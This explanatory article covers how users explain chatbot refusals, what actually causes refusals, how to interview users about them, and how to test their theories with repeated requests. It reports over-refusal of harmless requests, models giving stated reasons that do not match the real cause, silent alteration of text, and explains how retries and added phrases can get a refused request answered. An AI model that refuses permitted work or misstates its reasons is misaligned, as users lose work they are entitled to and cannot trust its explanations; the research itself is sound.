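# How users' folk theories of chatbot refusals affect trust, jailbreaking and oversight

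## What a folk theory is and what happens when a chatbot declines

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek refuse some requests. Often the company behind the chatbot intends this, because it does not want its product to help with a weapon or a fraud. Chatbots also refuse harmless requests, and they seldom reliably explain why. Users then come up with their own explanations. Researchers who study how people deal with technology call these informal, often partial explanations folk theories. People use them to make sense of a system and to decide how to act towards it.

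A refusal is a reply in which a chatbot openly declines all or part of a request. To track what chatbots decline, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, sent several of them the text of about 3,100 Wikipedia articles and told them to repeat it. On August 28, 2025, GPT-4.1, then one of OpenAI's main language models, declined to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China". Its reply described the passage as long, detailed and sensitive, and repeating it as "not practical due to the extraordinary length and complexity".

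Nobody asked ordinary users what they made of this reply, but their explanations might differ. One might believe the stated reason and send a shorter piece. Another might take the word "sensitive" to mean that OpenAI avoids offending China. Someone else might suspect copyright, a flag on their own account, or a weak model. Although the article is long, GPT-4.1 repeated longer ones more than 380 times in the audit, which is evidence against the stated reason, at least as a full explanation. The audit does not establish which of the other explanations is right. Refusals of this kind occurred for between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of the articles, depending on the system, so most users who meet one have few others to compare it with.

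### From thermostats to shadowbans

The term "folk theory" goes back to Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986). Kempton called these theories "folk" because a social group shares them and people learn them from everyday experience or from one another. He called them "theories" because they use abstractions, which apply to similar cases, allow predictions and guide behavior.

Kempton studied folk theories of the home thermostat. Some of the Michigan residents he interviewed held what he called the feedback theory, that the thermostat senses the temperature and turns the furnace on and off to keep it even. Others held a valve theory, that the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the heat come faster. Heating engineers endorse the feedback theory. Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but his evidence was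 thin. He relied on close interviews with 12 people, of whom two gave the theory in full and at least three in part, and on two small surveys by other researchers.

The valve theory was wrong about the furnace, but it often led people to sensible decisions. They turned the dial up in colder weather, which makes sense in a drafty house, and correctly predicted that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One informant's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, had concluded that turning the heat down at night saved nothing. The drawback of the valve theory was that people who held it constantly adjusted the dial.

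A folk theory can be true, and even a false one is harder to correct than a single mistaken belief, because it ties many beliefs together and keeps producing usable predictions. An informant Kempton calls Bill worked out part of the feedback theory during the interview, but said months later that he had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people said they had repeatedly failed to talk a spouse out of the valve theory. Kempton thought they had tried to correct one belief when they needed to replace a whole theory.

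The difference between a folk theory and a mental model is less sharp, and Kempton treated the two as closely related. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) describe a mental model as a functional blueprint of how a user thinks a system works, and a folk theory as a looser, broader set of guiding beliefs about the whole system. For example, a user who pictures a request passing through a filter and then a language model has a mental model, while one who thinks "they don't want you asking about China" has a folk theory, which needs no parts or mechanism.

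Research on social media revived the idea. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I Always Assumed That I Wasn't Really That Close to [Her]*, studied 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5 percent did not know that an algorithm chose what appeared in their feed. The title quotes a participant who had mistaken the algorithm's choices for evidence about a friendship. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, also based on interviews with 40 Facebook users, lists ten folk theories of the feed. They range from the modest theory that posts with more likes reach more people to one in which Facebook is all-seeing and unknowable.

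DeVito and colleagues then studied where such theories come from. In 28 interviews with people aged 19 to 25 around one American university, 89 percent drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with outside sources such as friends and magazines. About 61 percent held their theory loosely enough to revise it during the interview. The 29 percent who held firm tended to rely on their own observations. The sample is small and young, but the pattern matters for chatbots because people are usually alone when a chatbot refuses a request.

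The closest precedent for refusals is "shadowbanning", the suspicion that a platform is hiding a person's posts without telling them. Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, treats it as "algorithmic folklore", beliefs about moderation that users pass on informally and may conflict with official accounts. People who held these beliefs policed their own posts by rules they could only guess at. Savolainen left open whether the practice existed. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, argues that platforms widely reduce the visibility of posts they do not remove, and that some have never publicly acknowledged it. The folk theory was therefore at least partly right, although the companies' statements suggested otherwise. Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, draws on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and uses the phrase "black box gaslighting" for a platform's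 use of its authority over its own algorithm to make users doubt what they know.

Users' suspicions are still not necessarily reliable. Tech Policy Press' *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* describes research in which activists on both sides believed that platforms moderated abortion content for ideological reasons. Each side may be right about particular posts, but they cannot both be right that the platform consistently favors their opponents. Notifying users does not remove the uncertainty either. Instagram later began telling users when their content was ineligible for recommendation, but the pole dancers surveyed by Are (2026), in *Sexy jail and performative transparency*, found that they could learn from the notices that they had committed a violation, but not how to avoid another.

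### What can lie behind a refusal

A refusal can come from a chatbot's language model or from the product built around it. Lin (2026) distinguishes the two in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A company trains the model on a very large body of text, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine how likely each next word is. The company then trains it further on example answers and human ratings. This changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so a trained habit of refusing is not a separate part that somebody can remove. The user sees a polite refusal in the chatbot's usual voice, often with a reason and an offer of something else, such as a summary.

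A system prompt can lead to a refusal that looks much the same to the user. System prompts are standing instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the user's message, normally out of view. An airline's assistant instructed to discuss only flights will decline to write a poem that the same model would write elsewhere. Because the model writes the refusal itself, the user cannot tell from the screen whether it resulted from the airline's instructions or the model maker's training.

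A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or replies and flags those that may break a rule. When it stops a request, the language model may never write anything, and the user gets a fixed message or an error. Dai and colleagues sent correctly formed requests through DeepSeek's programming interface and received only the notice "Content Exists Risk", labelled as an invalid-request error. When a classifier checks the reply instead, the text may start to appear and then vanish. Lin describes filters in DeepSeek's app that interrupt or overwrite replies about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. This disappearance is one of the few visible clues to why a chatbot declined, and a company can remove it by holding the text back until the check is complete.

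Classifiers can also flag text for reasons the user would never think of. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.4 percent of the Wikipedia articles, 81.5 percent of those for violence. For example, it flagged a biographical passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. If ChatGPT applies the tool to its conversations, as Dai and colleagues assume, a user whose question about Biden's family went unanswered would probably suspect a political motive.

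Some products respond to a flag with a fallback, handing the request to a different model. If the product doesn't tell the user about the switch, the chatbot seems to change character mid-conversation, becoming more cautious or less able, and the user may blame the last thing they typed. Two models from one company can differ considerably in what they refuse. By September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1 was refusing 60 percent of the articles on Israel's global image, up from 20 percent two weeks before, while GPT-5 showed no such rise.

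Abstention is a refusal based on a lack of knowledge or confidence rather than a rule against the answer. The chatbot typically says "I don't know" or "I can't verify that", but this wording sometimes appears where it fits badly. GPT-5 declined to repeat the article "Tech bro", saying it could not verify the article's recent claims about real people. Repeating a text does not require verifying it, and GPT-5 repeated many other articles about events that happened after its training data ended.

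A chatbot may also decline because it lacks a capability, such as opening the file, reaching the website or producing that much text. But "can't" can mean either inability or prohibition, and users have only the word to go on. Length was the stated reason for 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals in the audit. When the researchers shortened the articles and tried again, some requests went through, but others were refused with length still given as the reason.

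Finally, an invisible safeguard is a measure that changes or weakens replies without telling the user. The user sees an ordinary answer, perhaps a less detailed one, which is hard to distinguish from an evasion, a reply that avoids the request without saying so. When given a passage on Taiwan to repeat, DeepSeek produced different text that described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". GPT models sometimes agreed to repeat an article but stopped partway. Either case could result from training or from a separate safeguard. The user may not notice a refusal in such cases, and so may not form a theory about it.

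Read from the screen backwards, the causes overlap as follows.

| What the user sees | What may have caused it |
|---|---|
| A polite refusal in the chatbot's usual voice | Training, a system prompt, a classifier with a worded message, a fallback model's own refusal |
| An error or a fixed notice | A classifier, or an ordinary technical fault |
| Text that appears and then vanishes | A classifier on the reply, or a display fault |
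| "I can't verify that" or "that is too long" | Abstention or missing capability, but also training or a system prompt |
| A fluent reply that leaves out or alters what the user asked for | Training, a system prompt, an unannounced fallback, missing capability, an invisible safeguard |

A refusal can also have several causes at once. DeepSeek-R1, as Lin explains, is censored both in its weights and by filters around the official app. Outsiders could establish this because DeepSeek published the weights. When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders cannot see which behavior comes from the model and which comes from the filters.

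### Why a second attempt may succeed

Even with every layer unchanged, a chatbot can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. At each step, the model outputs a list of probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word), and the product draws one from the list. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If the model gives word i the score z(i), the probability of drawing it is exp(z(i)/T) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all candidate words j. Near T = 0, the draw almost always picks the top-scoring word, and higher values make a different word more likely. Each word depends on those before it, so a reply that happens to open with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal.

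*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that at temperature 1.0, between 12 and 24 percent of test prompts, depending on the model, flipped between refusal and answer across repeated runs. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5 to 12 percent, partly because of small irregularities in the computation and partly because the judge that sorted the replies was inconsistent. Most prompts drew a refusal every time, and the flipping was concentrated in borderline cases. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that in newer open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, drawing ten replies at a higher temperature also produced more answers to prompts that the models normally refuse. Those tests go up to temperature 2.0, while chat products tend to run at low settings, so everyday users should see less of this variation.

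Dai and colleagues tested how repeating a request affects refusals by sending GPT-4.1 the same articles 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that article in the regular rounds.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a request 75 percent of the time, independently at each attempt. Then one in four users who try again will get something other than an open refusal, and the chance of at least one such reply in three attempts is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent. A user who adds "this is for school" before trying again will naturally credit those words, even if they made no difference. Providers also change their systems without announcing it. A user typically has two replies to compare, whereas the auditors, with 100 repetitions, concluded only that refusals about abortion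 had "likely" increased in September 2025.

### From explanation to action

The consequences of a refusal depend on the reply the user sees, how the user explains it, and what action seems sensible given that explanation.

Some experimental evidence supports the step from explanation to action. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation or when they could ask for one, and less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. Because the study concerned advice, not refusals, it supports only the general claim that cues about how a chatbot reached its output change what people do with that output.

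Knowing what someone believes about a refusal is not enough to predict what they will do, because a belief doesn't always lead to action. Bill believed that a high thermostat setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes avoided using one because he thought it sinfully wasteful. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* reports that eight of the 40 Facebook users, who had ten theories among them, could think of no way to change their feed.

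The consequence of acting on a folk theory depends on the real cause of the refusal, whatever the user believes. In the Uyghur article example, shortening the text works only if length was the obstacle. A user who suspects political censorship may move to another chatbot or complain in public, but if a classifier had reacted to descriptions of violence, the complaint points the company to the wrong fault. A user who fears a flag on their account may stop asking about sensitive topics, much as Savolainen's users policed their own posts. Another may think the refusal is a superficial restriction on a system that would otherwise answer, and turn to jailbreaking, which means trying to get a chatbot to give what it has refused or what its makers built it to refuse, whatever the motive.

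The valve theory of thermostats survived because turning up the dial did make the house warmer. Refusals give less dependable feedback. Each new attempt gives the user another reply to learn from, but because replies are sampled, an attempt can succeed by luck and seem to confirm the theory that prompted it.

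## Finding out how users explain refusals

A company that wants to predict what users will do after a refusal first has to find out what they think happened. It can read what users post without being asked, or it can ask them, and either method affects which explanations it finds.

### Complaints on forums

The most direct evidence comes from Reddit. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied posts and comments about blocked requests to six products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They searched seven forums for words such as "censor", "ban", "filter" and "refuse", and found 5,185 posts. They kept the 1,123 relevant ones, with a focus on creative work such as stories and pictures, and closely read a random 130 of these along with 3,839 comments.

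The users had their own folk theories. Some thought a single word had triggered a ban. One complained of a hidden counter of strikes against the account. Another suspected that ChatGPT treated people according to their past behavior, because it "always quit" with friends who constantly tried to break it. Others blamed the developers' personal bias, or chance. The main advantage of forum posts is that nobody had suggested these explanations to the users.

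The search terms are a weakness, though, because someone who writes "censored" or "violates" has already partly explained the refusal as the enforcement of a rule. A user who thought the chatbot couldn't do the task would probably choose other words and never enter the sample. The sample would also miss anyone who wrote nothing about the refusal. Gao and colleagues also illustrate the theories without counting them, so their study can show that a theory exists but not how common it is.

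Forums also over-represent angry users. In *Image Generation Policy Limits My Creative Freedom*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they have written more than 48 feedback posts. An analyst who counts posts would give that person as much weight as 48 people who each complained once. Gao and colleagues did, however, find users of three of the six products who approved of the moderation, including one who was glad that OpenAI was "protecting people" from faked evidence of adultery.

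Figures from forums and surveys are hard to compare. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that between 5 and 6 percent of posts on the main ChatGPT forum were about censorship or content policy. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, the share was 15.3 percent, or 26 of 170 answers. But those answers were to a question about frustrations, whereas the forum also includes feature requests and people's own projects. Neither figure shows what share of users meet refusals or how those users explain them.

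### Focus groups

Li, Kim and Lou held focus groups for *Into the black box* (2026) to learn how laypeople explain chatbots such as ChatGPT. They found that these folk theories cover three areas: knowledge sources and mechanisms, the characteristics people perceive in chatbots, and what users expect of them.

The study was about chatbots in general, but each area suggests a different explanation for a refusal. Someone thinking about where the chatbot gets its knowledge may conclude that it has no material on the subject. Someone thinking about its character may call it timid or prudish. Someone who expects a tool to do as it is told may look for whoever is stopping the chatbot.

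Li and colleagues also identified three ways people build their theories. People interpret terms they have heard, such as "machine learning", make sense of their own experiences with chatbots, and draw analogies to familiar objects. These theories then shape how they deal with chatbots.

Users can draw on terminology, experience or analogy to explain a refusal. Someone who thinks "machine learning" means that the chatbot learns from each conversation could easily conclude that it has learned to distrust them. Experience can mislead a user whose second attempt succeeds by luck. Comparing the chatbot to a search engine makes a refusal look like a missing result, while comparing it to a shop assistant makes the refusal look like company policy.

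Users also have to interpret the wording of a refusal notice. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of how well AI tools help to design interactive stories, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content". The researchers blamed overzealous filters, but someone with less experience might read the same notice as an accusation of hacking.

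Focus groups are useful for studying folk theories because people pick up these theories from one another, and a researcher can watch this happen in the discussion. But one confident speaker can also give the whole group a theory. This is a real risk because most of the people DeVito and colleagues interviewed about social media feeds held their theories loosely.

### Interviews and drawings

One-to-one interviews avoid that influence, but people can't always state what they believe. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people lacked clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and used words for human activity, such as "thinking", instead. A user who says "it thinks I'm dangerous" may therefore be expressing a theory about the chatbot's mind or just using the most convenient phrase.

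Drawing is one way round the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62. Each went through the steps of booking a New York hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, then drew where their information had gone, thinking aloud as they did so. The drawings and interviews revealed four mental models, which differ in the part the chatbot plays:

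- Key Player (four people, for Gemini): the chatbot actively handles the booking and exchanges information with its parent company. These people's trust in Google did not extend to Gemini.
- Medium (four people, for Gemini): the chatbot is a window onto the company, which does the real work together with plugins, the add-on services that search for hotels. Trust in the company extended to the chatbot, although people saw the two as separate.
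- Representation (four people, for Gemini): the chatbot and the company are the same thing, and people trusted or distrusted them as one.
- Agent (nine people for Gemini, all 21 for ChatGPT): the chatbot passes the request straight to the plugin, and the parent company does not appear at all.

Twelve of the 21 therefore had one mental model for Gemini and another for ChatGPT. A general question such as "How do chatbots work?" would not have revealed this.

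Although the drawings were about data, the same exercise could show who a person thinks is behind a refusal. For someone with the Representation model, "Gemini won't tell me" and "Google won't tell me" probably mean the same thing. Someone with the Agent model doesn't picture a company they could blame. It is unknown whether people apply the models they use for hotel bookings to refusals. Asking for a drawing may also push people to invent parts they had never thought about, so an interviewer should accept blanks, such as the question mark that one of Wang and colleagues' participants drew and called the "black box".

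In the study's pilot sessions, participants typed their own prompts and got inconsistent replies, so the researchers scripted the prompts and showed everyone a screenshot of a successful booking. Anyone interviewing users about refusals will face the same problem, because refusals also vary between attempts. A saved refusal gives every participant the same thing to explain, but people may care less about a refusal that someone else received.

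Paid remote interviews can also attract people who use AI to fake accounts of their experiences. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) report that some participants did this in interviews about using chatbots for their mental health. Asking to see the original conversation makes faking harder but does not rule it out.

### Paired scenarios

An interviewer can also ask people to compare examples. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Siren Song of LLMs* with 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29, many of them students of computing or design. Each person read eleven scenarios in which a chatbot gave two replies to the same message, one neutral and one manipulative. In one scenario, the manipulative reply praised a user for stopping their medication. None of the scenarios was about a refusal, but the interviewers asked many of the questions a study of refusals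 would need, including what people noticed and whom they held responsible.

Some participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them with its manipulative replies, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that a chatbot has no inner states, yet described its replies as if it cared, wanted something or felt disappointed. Shi and colleagues call these accounts "hybrid". A questionnaire that made people choose between "the chatbot decided" and "it is only a program" would not capture these hybrid accounts.

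Who people blamed depended on the scenario. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 people blamed the company, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. When it produced academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. Some blamed more than one party, and one said that a disclaimer, such as a warning that the system may be wrong, "puts the company in a grey area". The same 34 people judged every scenario, so a single question about who is responsible for what chatbots do would have missed these differences.

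Scenarios can suggest answers to participants, as this study shows. The interviewer asked whether anything in the two replies felt manipulative. If the participant said no, the interviewer explained the kind of manipulation the scenario was meant to contain, then continued with the other questions. One participant said, "I wouldn't have realized [it was manipulation] if it wasn't pointed out".

The paper's figures for recognition also don't match. It reports that participants recognized the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (82.9 percent), but also that they recognized it in about 7.5 of the 11 scenarios on average (68 percent). For the scenario about hidden training sources, it reports that 15 people recognized the manipulation in one place and 19 in another. The higher figures may include people who agreed only after hearing the definition, but the paper doesn't specify this. A researcher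 who shows someone a refusal and asks "Does this feel like censorship?" invites the same kind of agreement.

### Surveys and live tasks

Surveys reach more people, but respondents usually have to choose from a fixed set of answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey that asked what AI does when it responds to a prompt. Only 28 percent chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45 percent thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it followed a script. These results are useful clues to how people might explain a refusal, but respondents can choose an answer without ever having thought about the question before.

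What people see before answering questions also affects their answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants who watched a short video presenting language models as companions credited them with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than other participants did. A follow-up with 604 people found the same. A questionnaire about refusals that opens with a paragraph on AI safety will probably get more explanations about safety.

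A live task lets people react to something they have just seen. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. A similar task could have people encounter refusals and explain them immediately. The instructions would need to be more neutral, since people looking for unfairness are likely to read a refusal as unfair.

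### A catalogue of explanations

The evidence from all these methods is uneven. Some explanations appear repeatedly in users' own words about refusals. Others are plausible guesses supported by only a post or two, or come from studies of other topics. Evidence that users believe an explanation does not show that it is true.

The best-attested folk theory is that forbidden words trigger refusals. Gao and colleagues found it in many posts, especially about the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E. One user was sure that "headshot" was banned because of its violent meaning, even in a request for a portrait. Another described redoing a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter. None of the image services that blocked words had published a list of them, so users had to guess. It is less clear how common the theory is among people who use chatbots only for text.

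The belief that the filter is clumsy or random is nearly as well documented. Users described it as over-sensitive, saying, for example, that it treated innocent requests for pictures of children as child abuse. One called the whole thing "just an RNG game", meaning that a random number generator decides. The same study has only a few clear examples of users who believed the system held a record against them, through hidden strikes or a reputation for troublemaking.

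Political censorship is a harder explanation to assess because users call almost any block "censorship". One user making pencil sketches of foxes wrote that an image had "hit the censorship". *Beyond Benchmarks* also uses "censorship" as its label for over-refusal and creative blocks. Counting the word would greatly exaggerate how many people suspect political motives. A better example of that suspicion is a user who could not use Elon Musk's or Joe Rogan's name in an image prompt, though other famous names worked, and concluded that the developers were "letting their personal bias get in the way". On the main ChatGPT forum, complaints of bias in ChatGPT's responses made up 1.6 percent of posts in the early period that *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* covers and 0.5 percent in the late one. It is well documented that people suspect bias, but not that they commonly explain refusals by politics.

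There is surprisingly little evidence that users explain refusals as legal self-protection. The nearest example is the participant in Shi and colleagues' study who thought a disclaimer blurred the company's responsibility, but that concerned warnings, not refusals. Some refusals do read like liability notices. When a user asked Gemini for a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps, it replied that this could be dangerous and needed a professional. The user found the reason absurd but, as far as the quotation shows, did not attribute it to legal concerns. In *Restrictions in AI Content Generation*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user suspects the company of removing a feedback button and staying silent to avoid complaints, which is a suspicion about public relations more than law.

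A refusal can also sound like a moral judgement of the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways chatbots decline, includes a reply in which the older model GPT-3.5 declined a request and then reminded the user to use AI "responsibly and ethically". Such wording may make people feel judged, but a classification of replies can't show whether it does. The nearest evidence about people's reactions is in *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), where a chatbot tried to persuade Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to be more civil. Participants often found it condescending, and one accused it of "gaslighting". But these people were chosen because of their behavior, so they had more reason to feel judged than an ordinary user whose harmless request is refused.

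Users may often put refusals down to inability, and this explanation may be under-recorded. Chatbots sometimes offer it, as when GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for declining to repeat an article, and the 45 percent who picture a database could easily suppose that an answer isn't in it. Examples from users are scarce, perhaps because few people post angrily about things a tool really can't do. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new model releases, paraphrases a paying user who asked ChatGPT every day whether it could use the camera and was repeatedly told no. The user was annoyed at not yet having a feature that OpenAI had demonstrated, so the example only partly reflects a belief about ability.

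The same study has the best example of a user suspecting a secret switch to another model. After the release of GPT-5.1, a user complained that the app ignored their choice of model and "uses whatever it feels like". Another quoted complaint is about "blanket refusals". Nothing connects the two complaints, so the idea that users blame refusals on model switches is still a guess based on anecdotes.

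The user in *Restrictions in AI Content Generation* comes closest to describing a chatbot whose "true self" is held back by rules, reporting that ChatGPT sometimes "disagrees" with its own content policy and finds a flag unreasonable. This treats the chatbot and the rules as opposing parties. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that users often blamed updates or stronger censorship when a partner's replies became shorter or shallower. One wrote that an update "won't let me do ANY romance like it used to". But believing that a company has damaged or replaced a partner is different from believing that the partner is still there but silenced. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, some users called it the first "killing" of an AI model, which fits the belief that a partner has been replaced better than the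 belief that it has been silenced.

Several of these explanations produce the same complaint, "it won't let me". A follow-up question can help to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Evidence that users hold it | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | Many posts, mostly about image generators | Would it work if you changed one word? |
| Clumsy or random filter | Many posts | Would the same request work tomorrow? |
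| A record held against the user | A few clear examples | Would a friend get the same reply? |
| Political censorship | Suspicions of bias are documented, political ones less so | Can you think of a similar request that it would accept? |
| Legal self-protection | Remarks about disclaimers, not refusals | What would happen to the company if it had answered? |
| Moral judgement of the user | A related case, the civility chatbot | How did the reply make you feel about having asked? |
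| Inability | Indirect, and probably under-recorded | Could it answer if the company allowed it to? |
| Secret switch to a worse model | Anecdotes | Was it the same chatbot before and after? |
| "True self" held back by rules | Anecdotes | Is the chatbot one thing and the rule another? |

### A short interview protocol

Asking these questions too early would suggest to people the explanations the questions are meant to detect. A short interview should therefore start with what the person saw and leave the catalogue until last.

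Interviews work best when participants discuss a recent refusal of their own, with the conversation open on the screen. The interviewer should note the product, the date, the model shown and the exact wording, so that researchers can later test the participant's explanation against the real cause. Recruitment should not depend on complaints, or the interviews will have the same bias as the forums. The interviewer should also avoid the words "refused", "censored", "filter" and "safety" until the participant uses them.

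1. "What happened here?" The participant describes the exchange in their own words. Some may not see it as a refusal at all.
2. "Why do you think that happened?" After the first answer, the interviewer asks whether anything else could explain it. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.
3. "What makes you think so?" The answer may be an earlier experience, a word in the reply, a comparison with something familiar or a remark by a friend.
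4. "Who or what decided?" A participant who struggles to say can sketch what happened between sending the message and getting the reply.
5. "What would you try next, if anything?" The interviewer then asks what result the participant expects, and what they would think if it didn't happen. If the conversation continued after the refusal, the next message shows what they actually did.
6. Only now does the interviewer use the follow-up questions from the catalogue, and records the answers separately from those the participant gave unprompted.

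The notes should keep the participant's wording and allow for more than one explanation. Someone who says "I know it's only a program, but it thinks I'm a hacker" has given two explanations, and the interviewer should ask which one they would base their next attempt on.

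## Testing users' explanations against the real cause

An interview can establish what a user believes about a refusal, but not whether the belief is true. Testing the belief requires turning it into a prediction that could fail, then sending the chatbot enough requests to check it. For example, if a user is right that a forbidden word caused the refusal, the request should go through without that word. Asking the chatbot why it refused is no substitute, because it may give a plausible reason that is not the real one. Users do test their theories, but often with only one new attempt, which is usually not enough.

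### Why one retry misleads

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to write a scene in which a dinner guest is poisoned, for a murder-mystery party. The request is harmless, but the chatbot refuses it 40 percent of the time, at random, so 400 people get a refusal. All 400 try again in a new conversation, adding "this is only a game". The phrase has no effect, so the chatbot again answers 60 percent of the time, and 240 people get their scene. Each of them saw the request fail without the phrase and succeed with it, so they naturally credit the phrase.

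The evidence against their theory is that 600 people got the scene at the first attempt without the phrase, but those people have no reason to mention it. The 160 who failed twice may also keep believing the theory. If they try a stronger phrase that is just as useless, 96 of them will succeed and credit the new phrase.

A tester could tell the two accounts apart by sending the original request 20 times and the version with the phrase 20 times, starting a new conversation each time. If the phrase does nothing, the chatbot should refuse about eight times in each batch. If the phrase removes the cause of the refusals, the chatbot should refuse about eight times in the first batch and hardly ever in the second. The chance that a useless phrase would get 20 answers out of 20 is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

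Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Two batches of the same request would differ by three or more refusals about 42 percent of the time, so a result of eight refusals against five supports neither account. If the phrase cut the refusal rate from 40 to 20 percent, the tester would need about 80 repeats of each wording to have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result.

Some precautions make the test fairer. If the tester alternates the two wordings, a change to the system partway through affects both. A third version with an irrelevant addition, such as "the party is on Saturday", helps show whether the meaning of the phrase matters or any extra words would have the same effect. Starting a new conversation each time keeps an earlier refusal from influencing the next reply. The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*,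 two AI judges with the same instructions agreed on only 89.1 percent of the replies that both had labelled.

The 40 percent is invented, but *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) found that current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sometimes answered an unchanged request that they had earlier refused. Decisions are also much less consistent on some subjects than on others. *The Instability of Safety* reports that every request about self-harm got the same decision in at least 16 of 20 runs, but 89.3 percent of requests for copyrighted material did not. Someone who asks for song lyrics may therefore learn especially little from a second attempt, although that research used small open models and prompts from tests of harmful requests.

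Testing can also show that the user is right. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined false refusals, which are refusals of requests that the provider's own rules allow. Several open models refused more often when the prompt left them free not to answer. In a task about judging offensive language, Llama 3 8B refused 54.64 percent of these prompts. The wording made little or no difference in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A phrase's success with one kind of request is therefore weak evidence that it works for others.

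### One article, several chatbots

Another common test is to give the same request to a different chatbot. One user described online how Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarize a magazine article about AI in the Gaza war, citing "blocked content". It also declined a think-tank report on the subject. The user wondered whether Copilot couldn't open the files, so they tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All three did the task, and the user inferred that Copilot's refusal was deliberate.

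The comparison shows that the task was possible and that the article was not off limits to chatbots in general, so it is more informative than another attempt with Copilot alone. But the four products differ in their models, system prompts, classifiers and access to websites, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the refusal.

Chance could also explain the result. If all four chatbots refused such documents at random 40 percent of the time, the probability that Copilot, having refused the first document, would also refuse the second while the other three accepted the task would be 0.4 × 0.6³, or about 9 percent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one, especially since people with less striking results are less likely to write about them.

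A better test would change one thing at a time within Copilot, with repeats:

- Pasting in the article's text instead of giving a link or file would test whether access was the problem.
- An article from the same magazine on a harmless subject would test whether Copilot was blocking the source.
- An equally violent article about another war would help to separate a rule about Gaza from a reaction to violence.
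- Trying both a work account and a personal one would test whether an employer's settings were responsible.

Even if Copilot consistently refused articles about Gaza and accepted the others, this would not prove anyone had decided to block the subject. A classifier can react to a topic its makers never considered, as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the passage about Joe Biden's family. To show a deliberate choice, an investigator needs evidence of what people at the company did, such as a written policy or an instruction in the system prompt.

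### Lin's six misconceptions

A repeat test is useful only if the tester knows which explanations to compare. For this purpose, Lin offers a diagnostic table of six popular beliefs about language models. For each belief, it gives the truth in it, the distinction it overlooks and a question that would expose the error. The version below is shortened. Its entry for the truth in the fifth belief comes from Lin's text, because the entry in the original table is an objection to the belief.

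| Misconception | What is right in it | What it overlooks | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | Their basic training is to predict the next token | Later training and added tools change what the product can do | How does behavior change when the model can use tools? |
| They produce the average of the internet | They learn which continuations of a text are likely | One reply is a sample, and depends on the prompt and settings | What happens with other prompts and settings? |
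| They just memorize their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most replies recombine patterns from many sources | Is this reply actually a copy, or nearly one? |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but products may store information elsewhere | Weights, the current conversation and stored records are different kinds of memory | Where does this product store information, and how does it reuse it? |
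| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate, removable filters | Training changes the model itself | What changes with the training when the filters stay the same? |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a humanlike mind | Competence at a task is different from having beliefs or goals | Which tasks can the system do reliably? |

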